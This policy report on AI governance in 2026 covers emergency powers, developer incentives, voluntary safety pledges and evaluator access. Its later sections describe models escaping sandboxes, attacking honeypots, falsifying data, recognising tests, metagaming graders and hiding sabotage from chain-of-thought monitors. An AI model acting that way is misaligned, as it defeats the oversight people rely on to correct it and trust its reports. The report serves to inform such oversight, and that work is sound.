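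The tool would also crash about 30 of the 3,000 servers, some of which could be in hospitals, and players should ask who would be liable. The warrant doesn't apply abroad. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its members to keep a contact point open around the clock and to help each other preserve data quickly, but it doesn't allow one country's police to delete files in another. China hasn't joined the convention.

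At hour 60, the players consider what declaring an emergency would allow. The agent's copies in China strengthen the president's argument that the threat is now partly foreign. A 1934 communications law goes much further and lets the president close or take control of wire communications facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. The president could therefore gain the strongest powers by blaming a foreign state, even though the players already know that the agent came from an American laboratory. This incentive is dangerous because RAND's players found they could not confront China and work with it at the same time.

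A British version of the game would run differently from hour 20 onward. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious harm to human welfare, including by disrupting communications, and existing law is too weak or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has ever used these powers, so British players would have to decide whether the emergency justifies using them for the first time.

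The facilitator stops the game at hour 72. The most useful part of the record is how long it took, after each question, for someone to name a legal power that the lawyer accepted. The notetaker also records the questions for which nobody did. Each of these gaps is then assigned to one official, with a deadline. The government should publish the list of gaps, without details that would help an attacker, because a secret list is easy to abandon when the next political crisis draws staff away. It should rerun the scenario within six months with different people, since the original players could pass from memory.

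### Congress as a rapid responder

After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for "well-defined government response capabilities, in place before the next major incident". Some members of Congress have offered to provide a small part of this. In November 2026 more than two dozen House members formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess the cause and inform Congress's response.

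A caucus is an informal group that can't issue subpoenas or order a shutdown, so it could not have answered any of the four questions in the scenario above. Its reliance on contacts is also a weakness, because AI companies are rehearsing too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which draws on reporting by Axios, describes private exercises at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers about a rogue AI attacking critical infrastructure. The companies also practise how to educate Congress after a major incident. OpenAI said it doesn't treat such scenarios as inevitable. Companies are sensible to prepare, but the first explanation the caucus hears may be one a company has rehearsed.

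The caucus could do more good before an emergency, by preparing a bill as British officials did after Cygnus. The bill would say who may order a model's suspension, on what evidence, for how long and how quickly a court must review the order. People who want binding rules would get a legal power to stop a dangerous system. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has already called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. People who fear government overreach would have time to argue for narrow limits, which is hard to do 60 hours into an emergency. Members could test the draft by running the 72-hour scenario with two groups, one under current law and one under the bill.

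## Keeping developers' cooperation as commercial stakes rise

Officials depend on the developer's goodwill for most of the first day in the 72-hour scenario, and American officials depend on it in calmer times too. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the two companies agreed in 2024 to give the government's testing institute access to major new models, but only through memorandums of understanding. Companies also choose whether to join the newer federal reviews of hacking ability, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that several had still not seen the details on the day of the August briefing. METR went into OpenAI by invitation. No US law in force would stop a developer from ending these arrangements if they became too expensive.

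### When cooperation pays

A developer that cared only about money would go on cooperating while

D + I < p × (F + T + L)

The left side is what the company loses by cooperating. D is the loss from delaying a model, and I is the loss from disclosure, which includes secrets that reach rivals and evidence that prosecutors can use. The right side is the expected loss from defecting, which is the chance that outsiders notice (p) multiplied by the sum of the penalties (F), the lost trust of customers, staff and investors (T), and the losses from any harsher law that follows (L).

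Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion, citing one unnamed source. At $65 billion a year, a week's revenue is about $1.25 billion. Delaying one model forfeits only part of that, because customers keep paying for the models they already have. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, each week of delay would cost about $125 million, or $18 million a day. The table shows how long a delay would have to last to cost as much as the largest fines in the laws on frontier models.

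| Maximum fine | Amount | Delay that costs as much | Same, if the company expects a one-in-four chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 1.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| EU, 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion | 109 days | 27 days |

A court could find several violations, but it would take about 18 first violations for the fines to match the cost of a single day's delay. The American fines therefore give a company of this size almost no reason to wait. They are also fixed, so they matter less as revenue grows, while the EU's fine grows with the company. The EU figure is an overestimate, because the Commission bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, which is much lower than the current run rate for a company growing this fast.

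In the United States, developers' cooperation has to depend mainly on their need to keep customers' trust and their fear of harsher law. These incentives can be large. If customers who account for 2 per cent of revenue left for a year, the company would lose $1.3 billion, as much as 73 days of delay would cost. But customers leave only if they hear about the problem, so the expected loss depends heavily on p.

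Cooperation also uses computing capacity and can expose developers to legal risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If that is added to the work being monitored and the number of chips is fixed, monitoring takes up about a sixth of the company's capacity. California's lawsuit also uses OpenAI's own reports against it, which makes the next disclosure look riskier.

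The inequality leaves out conviction. Some founders and many staff at these companies believe AI could be catastrophic, and they may accept losses that a pure profit-seeker wouldn't. It also treats D as fixed, although D depends on what rivals do. A company that waits loses customers to competitors that release, but it loses much less if they wait too. Anthropic gave this dependence on rivals as its main reason for changing its safety policy in February 2026.

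### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

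Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that stronger models are available before they finish. Second, the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, one company can't achieve some safeguards alone, such as protecting a model against the most capable state hackers.

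The third reason doesn't justify the change by itself, since the old pledge required a pause precisely when the company couldn't build a safeguard. The rest of the argument depends on competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

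The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors and on a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
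- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying.

None of these requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous kind of race. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still lists the commitments related to competitors. The company has clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

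People disagree about whether this was a broken promise. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A critic in the post's LessWrong discussion replied that the old text read as unconditional, and that the company could have written the promise as conditional. The insider has the better case on what the company was formally free to do, but the critic is more convincing about how people understood the pledge. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

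The change was mixed for a government that wants to learn. Anthropic promised less action but more information, with a report on its models' risks every three to six months and outside review in some cases. In April it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of changes).

The state laws probably do little to bind Anthropic to the pledge it dropped. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Even if the pledge had been in that document, SB 53 would have let the company remove it as long as it published a justification within 30 days.

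### How well companies kept earlier promises

Anthropic's change was unusual mainly because the company announced it. Researchers have also checked whether companies kept promises they had not formally withdrawn. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments with the Biden White House on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on eight commitments, based on what the companies had made public. The average score was just over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on that commitment.

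These scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour. A company with excellent security would get no points if it published nothing about it, and there are good reasons not to describe security in detail. But the promise was public, and outsiders can't penalise a company for breaking it if they can't tell whether it has been kept. In the inequality, p was close to zero for most of these companies.

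In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several lapses under its own policy, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late. It responded by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be right, and the delay was trivial, but the episode shows how a voluntary rule tends to change after a company misses a target, because the same company rewrites it.

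### Pauses and a shelved model

Developers have also made sacrifices in 2026. The table lists the main cases, what prompted each, and whether the public already knew about the problem.

| When | What the company did | What prompted it | Was the problem already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a joint risk assessment | METR's planned study | No |
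| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Yes |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks | Its models' break-ins during tests | Yes, Anthropic had disclosed them in July |
| September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | An agent's escape on 20 September | Not this escape, but similar ones |
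| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | No |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes its August pauses, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its own. Both came while reporters and officials were asking what the companies would do.

The September pause is harder to classify. OpenAI halted its most capable models after a model in training used a flaw in the settings of the internet's address system to gain limited internet access. The company found this escape itself, but the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, which the company had disclosed hours before. Either way, the pause was expensive. For a company the size of the one in the example above, losing 11 days from a release would cost nearly $200 million. Anthropic also released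 Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, around the time OpenAI was stopping.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer will hold back a model without a public scandal over it. The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The public learned of the test results and the decision at the same time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the model as an example of the company pacing its releases, and adds that developers of a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release.

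But OpenAI made the decision while California was investigating it, and a second incident with a released model would have been ruinous, so both T and L were unusually high that month. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by early December, so the company gave up perhaps two months of sales and kept its place in the market. The case fits both the inequality and the view that OpenAI has become more careful. If OpenAI shelved a model when T and L were low, that would support the second explanation.

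METR's joint assessment is the better sign of underlying goodwill because no scandal was needed to bring it about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks the four companies for more direct access and more editorial independence than in its previous work. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (copies running outside the company's control), but couldn't yet make them hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. It could give this useful warning only because the companies had granted it access.

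### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) connects Amodei's essay to researchers who had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology. Amodei made his pledge after the summer's incidents had become well known.

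Anthropic has since carried out much of it. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish and can ask them to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks, although a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its inspectors to leave.

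METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists Accenture and Hugging Face among the other organisations Anthropic has approached.

Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, some evaluators have called in an open letter for anyone embedded in a developer to have no other major commercial ties to it. METR is in a stronger position. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

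OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff whatever the contracts allow.

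Evaluators who can lose their access may also soften what they write, a pressure METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and companies. Still, one case suggests that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access. In the spring, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the small sample and framing of the staff survey behind it. Anthropic responded over the following months by giving METR more access. This case involves only one company and one evaluator, and nobody has yet seen how a company responds to a harsh report the week before an important release.

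### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments fit on one page. Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from getting into other systems.
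2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone acts on them.

The design is sensible. The second and third layers would have been useful at OpenAI in June, when staff did not act on an alert about agents scanning the network. But the Accord creates no legal duty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the Accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method, so a clean audit could mean something different at each of the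 six companies.

There was little public sign of progress until 3 December, 65 days after the signing. That day, officials met the six companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day.

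These deadlines make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises. If the companies meet them, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But the auditors may be in place a month before the minimum standards are, and could have only the company's own controls to audit against. Nothing announced on 3 December requires the companies to publish an auditor's findings. If they don't, p will stay low and the public will learn only that the companies have auditors.

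The Accord also gets little help from L, because a president who opposes new AI rules can't easily threaten the companies with them, though Congress and the states can. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. That deadline falls at the start of February, just after the last of the Accord's dates, so the task force could state in its report which companies had met them.

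### Why companies ask for binding rules

Several developers want laws that would bind them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before California's governor signed it. In its scaling policy, Anthropic now calls for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety case, ideally under national regulation. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework by June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, and in September it called for mandatory national rules.

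Large developers sometimes support rules because they can afford compliance costs that would sink a small competitor. But they also have a legitimate reason to support a rule that makes every developer wait, since each then loses less ground to competitors by waiting. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI made this argument on 1 December. OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed that all developers prove their safeguards at agreed thresholds before going further. It did not specify where the first threshold would lie or how a developer would pass it, and those two details would determine whether the rule ever delayed anyone.

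### Making cooperation last

Governments can change the sum in several ways, and each works on a different part of it.

**Legal duties** raise the penalties and give inspectors a right of entry that a company can't withdraw. They also lower D, because rivals face the same delay. Current American fines are too small to have much effect on their own. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, testing before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. Legal duties also hinder learning, because companies tend to give inspectors only what the law requires. No American statute requires anything close to the access METR now has at Anthropic, and a law that set a low standard could reduce access.

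**Safe harbours** reward cooperation instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits for damages (tort liability) when customers misuse their models. Several bodies would compete, which would let governments compare different rules. The proposal includes safeguards because these bodies might compete by being lenient. Ball would also regulate the company as a whole, including its unreleased models, which would suit the failures of 2026.

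Protection from lawsuits over customer misuse is less useful when a developer's own agents escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and no customer had misused anything, so the protection would have been irrelevant. A developer worried mostly about escaped agents would therefore gain little from joining, though one that feared lawsuits over a customer's cyberattack might gain a great deal. The certifying bodies could still require members to contain their agents.

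Ball also notes that competitors who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, and that a third party could share it for them. This matters for the Accord, under which the six companies have agreed to meet regularly and set standards. If the companies discussed delaying releases together, they would need legal protection.

**Procurement conditions** use the government's position as a customer. If federal agencies accounted for 2 per cent of a developer's revenue, losing their business for a year would cost the developer as much as the 73 days of delay calculated earlier. An agency can often write such conditions into a contract without a new statute. OpenAI's blueprint includes a procurement gate of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint presents its obligations as a list, although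 they have to be put in place in sequence. The gate, the audits and the comparable transparency reports all depend on prerequisites that OpenAI doesn't state. For example, an agency can't refuse to buy from a company that fails its audit until someone has decided what counts as passing.

Procurement is also the easiest of the three to abuse. The Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk has already shown developers that a government customer can punish them for reasons that may have little to do with safety. Fixed criteria and a right of appeal would help prevent abuse.

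These tools take time to build, and evaluators could lose access in the meantime. A state could guard against that with a much smaller rule. Any large developer that ended or narrowed an outside evaluator's access would have to tell the state why within, say, ten days, and the evaluator could publish a reply. The developer could still withdraw access, but not quietly, which raises p and adds almost no burden for a company that is cooperating. The rule might make some developers reluctant to let evaluators in at all, so a state should try it first with existing arrangements, such as METR's at Anthropic, and watch whether new ones stop appearing.

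## Judging whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

When METR's researchers work inside Anthropic, they learn about the models Anthropic has now, but the rules governments draw from such work will apply to models nobody has built yet. That makes it hard to check whether the lessons will transfer. Some lessons are much safer to apply to future models than others, and a government can often tell which by asking what each lesson depends on.

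Procedural lessons depend on institutions, and cover how many staff a regulator needs to read incident reports, whether it has a secure channel to each developer, how long companies take to report, and which law lets an official order a shutdown. For example, California's emergency office has no power to stop a test, and a more capable model won't change that. Technical lessons depend on how models behave, so a new model can make any of them wrong even if the rule hasn't changed. These lessons cover which test detects a danger, which safeguard is enough, and which measurement separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

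Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, draw a related distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to pass process rules early, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

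The two distinctions don't match exactly. A duty to register frontier models is a process rule, but deciding which models count requires a technical judgement about what makes a model dangerous. Many AI rules similarly combine a procedural duty with a numerical threshold. The duty can last for decades while the threshold goes out of date in a year or two.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most pessimistic case about technical lessons in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, it runs as follows:

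1. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again.
2. At some point AI systems will be able to defeat humanity if they try. Before that point people survive their mistakes, and after it they don't.
3. No test before that point can reproduce the most important condition after it, which is that the system really could succeed.
4. A safety method that people have tried only on weaker systems must therefore work the first time on a system that could kill them.

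They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't recall for repairs. They also believe current methods are nowhere near good enough to work the first time, but someone could accept the four steps and be more hopeful about the methods.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes much the same difficulty in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) as a leap from safe settings to dangerous ones. Developers can train and test an AI only where its misbehaviour would do limited harm, but they need it to behave well where it has a real chance of seizing power. Carlsmith thinks they can make progress by splitting the problem up. They would first get good behaviour in safe settings, then make sure the AI isn't faking it, then study how good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar settings. They can do much of that work on weaker systems.

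The central problem for any government that hopes to learn from tests is that models may fake good behaviour. If a model behaves well because it believes someone is checking, its test record doesn't show how it will behave when it believes nobody is. So it matters a great deal whether models can recognise tests, and whether people can see why a model behaved as it did.

### Models that recognise tests

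Tests often contain cues that reveal they are tests. Research summarised in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models pick up on testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversations. Models' judgements of which scenarios look real also agree closely with people's, so a test that looks artificial to its designer will probably look artificial to the model.

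The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's training of o3, a reasoning model from 2025. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) covers a stretch of training that aimed to make the model more capable, before any safety training. At different points in this stretch, OpenAI ran the model through alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2 per cent early on to 20.6 per cent later.

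Several conditions limit what this shows. OpenAI hadn't trained the model on alignment tests, so the awareness arose as a by-product of training on other tasks. This kind of awareness stayed at zero throughout on capability tests. The figure counts only suspicions that the model wrote down. The rate of misbehaviour in the tests showed no significant net change, so the model's growing suspicion did not make it look safer in this run.

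OpenAI found that a broader habit also became more common in capability tests. It calls this habit metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. In one test, a model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered cheating, worked out that a monitor might see the code run, and decided to obey. A tester who saw only the answer would have recorded good behaviour, but the model's reasoning suggests it might have cheated if it had been sure it wasn't monitored.

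Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and worked with OpenAI on these tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers deleted the model's reasoning about being tested, and less common when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. Both effects were partial, so awareness explains some of the good behaviour but probably not all of it.

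Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share *a* of the runs. Testers will then see only (1 − *a*) of the true misbehaviour, and should multiply what they see by 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). For voiced suspicion, at 20.6 per cent, the correction is a modest 1.26. At 50 per cent it would be 2, and at 95 per cent it would be 20. The danger is suspicion that the model doesn't write down, which could occur in almost none of the runs or almost all of them. The correction would also be larger if models were most suspicious in the scenarios that tempt them most.

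Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why that uncertainty matters. In a simulated research task, according to OpenAI, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. Across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6 per cent at its maximum setting. If Sol never suspected a test, and Astra were just as willing to falsify data but never did so when it suspected one, Astra would have had to suspect a test in about 99.5 per cent of the runs to produce this result. Either Astra is much more honest than Sol at this task, or it almost always suspects a test and usually doesn't write that down. The first explanation looks more likely, but Apollo had only three days with the model and concluded that the low rates are not substantial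 evidence either way.

OpenAI has other evidence that the improvement is real. In the simulation of past coding work described earlier, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI left out every case where either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer in the full set, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the gain.

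Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. AISI notes in the same system card that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model that is often tested in simulated environments might treat a real one as another test. Governments would want to know about this risk before requiring many more simulations, and nobody has yet measured how common the mistake is.

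Testers can respond by building more realistic tests, but this gets harder with each generation. Hobbhahn says his team now spends part of its time convincing models that a scenario is real. One OpenAI model, o4-mini, did not accept that a system called o4 could exist, so the team had to rewrite the scenario to fit the model's false beliefs. He also worries that training this awareness away could merely make it less visible. This may have happened at OpenAI, where safety training cut metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent in a test about falsifying logs. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its bad reasons.

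### Reasoning that is harder to read

If a model behaves well in a test, one way to see why is to read its reasoning. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought as they work, and developers use other models to scan it for signs of misconduct. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

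A year or so later, chain-of-thought monitoring had become weaker. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how much monitors can learn from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. The main reason is that Astra writes less. Its reasoning is shorter than Sol's, more often empty, and leaves out evidence that a monitor needs. In some tests, researchers planted a hint that changed Astra's answers, and its reasoning then gave a seemingly independent argument for the new answer without revealing the hint's influence. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold in length.

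Astra is also better at evading monitors on request. In one test, OpenAI told it to secretly carry out sabotage alongside ordinary coding work. Astra redirected a request to an unmonitored system and described the change as a permitted, narrow test. A monitor that could see everything Astra wrote and did, but not the sabotage instruction, didn't rate this as suspicious enough to flag.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) qualifies these findings. Most of them come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide real reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. If that is right, Astra can conceal only tasks it can do without much thinking. Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning did far better than monitors that see only its reasoning, and in the sabotage tests almost nothing got past the most sensitive of them.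 OpenAI also judges that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, disputes some of this. It argues that OpenAI's confidence about hidden reasoning goes beyond its evidence, and that some of Astra's better behaviour may be a warning sign. The first point is fair, since failing to find an ability in a few months of testing is weak evidence that a model lacks it. The second is hard to test, because both good and bad behaviour would count as grounds for worry.

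A safeguard that regulators rely on can weaken without anyone removing it. A government that had approved chain-of-thought monitoring based on the evidence from Sol would have got less protection from the same monitor applied to Astra. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it gave no figure for the limit.

### The reply from gradual progress

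Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a single fatal leap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to change too. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the useful products people build with them, and adoption, which is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, nobody gives a system a consequential job until it has proved reliable in less consequential ones, so a badly designed system fails early, while the harm is still small. They prefer policies that make society more resilient, which would be useful in many different futures.

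Developers that release models gradually similarly argue that lessons from one model largely apply to the next, because each generation is only somewhat stronger than the last. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It studies how each model behaves in real use and improves the safeguards before releasing the next.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is a good example of this working. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the attack, and planted a honeypot, a weakly defended service nearby that held the answer but lay outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol launched a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of attempts. Astra never did, and solved 1.3 per cent of the problems legitimately. OpenAI says it didn't build honeypots into the training to target this test, though its training penalises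 cheating in general. It also tested whether agents would follow improper instructions they found on a message board. Sol followed them 52 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

An embarrassing failure in July led to a test by September, and the next model did much better on it. OpenAI cautions that the test uses planted services in one kind of task and provides limited evidence about others. Astra also speculated more than usual about the set-up, mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible. Astra did worse than Sol on AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, which shows that lessons drawn from one incident can fail to cover a similar one.

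The events of 2026 exposed a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on the caution of organisations that adopt AI to protect people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, so no cautious customer stood between them and the internet. Gradual adoption protects people much less when a model escapes before anyone has decided whether to trust it.

Whether failures stay informative also depends on the kind of failure. A system that misunderstands its instructions will usually show it in easy tasks, but one that conceals its aims would avoid the failures people could learn from and would look most reliable shortly before it acted. Safety engineers know a milder version of this problem. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth, which destroyed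 it in 1986.

The pessimists' argument also has a gap. It is strongest if weaker systems give no useful sign of what stronger ones will do, but so far they have given many. OpenAI's agents speculated about graders, tried to cheat and left messages for one another, all in text that investigators could later read. A patient deceiver would have left much less evidence. Hobbhahn told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that researchers have a limited time in which models are capable enough for people to study scheming but can't yet hide it completely. If he is right, lessons about deception are worth collecting now, before the evidence gets harder to obtain.

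Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil*, in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI isn't meaningful because there is no past data. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, and an equally good reason to distrust confidence that the next step will resemble the earlier ones.

### How the compute threshold aged

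Lawmakers have already seen one technical lesson weaken. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by using more data and computing power in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Researchers could roughly forecast a model's performance from these inputs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that this appealed to governments because large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so officials could see who was building what. A rule based on a single number would also keep the burden on a few rich companies.

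The American figure of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the state laws still use the figure.

By early 2025 developers were turning to reasoning models, which improve through further training on problems and through longer thinking each time someone uses them. Caputo reported that several developers were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, though people disputed this, and that a shortage of good text might be the cause. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and leading models already seemed to use about 15 trillion.

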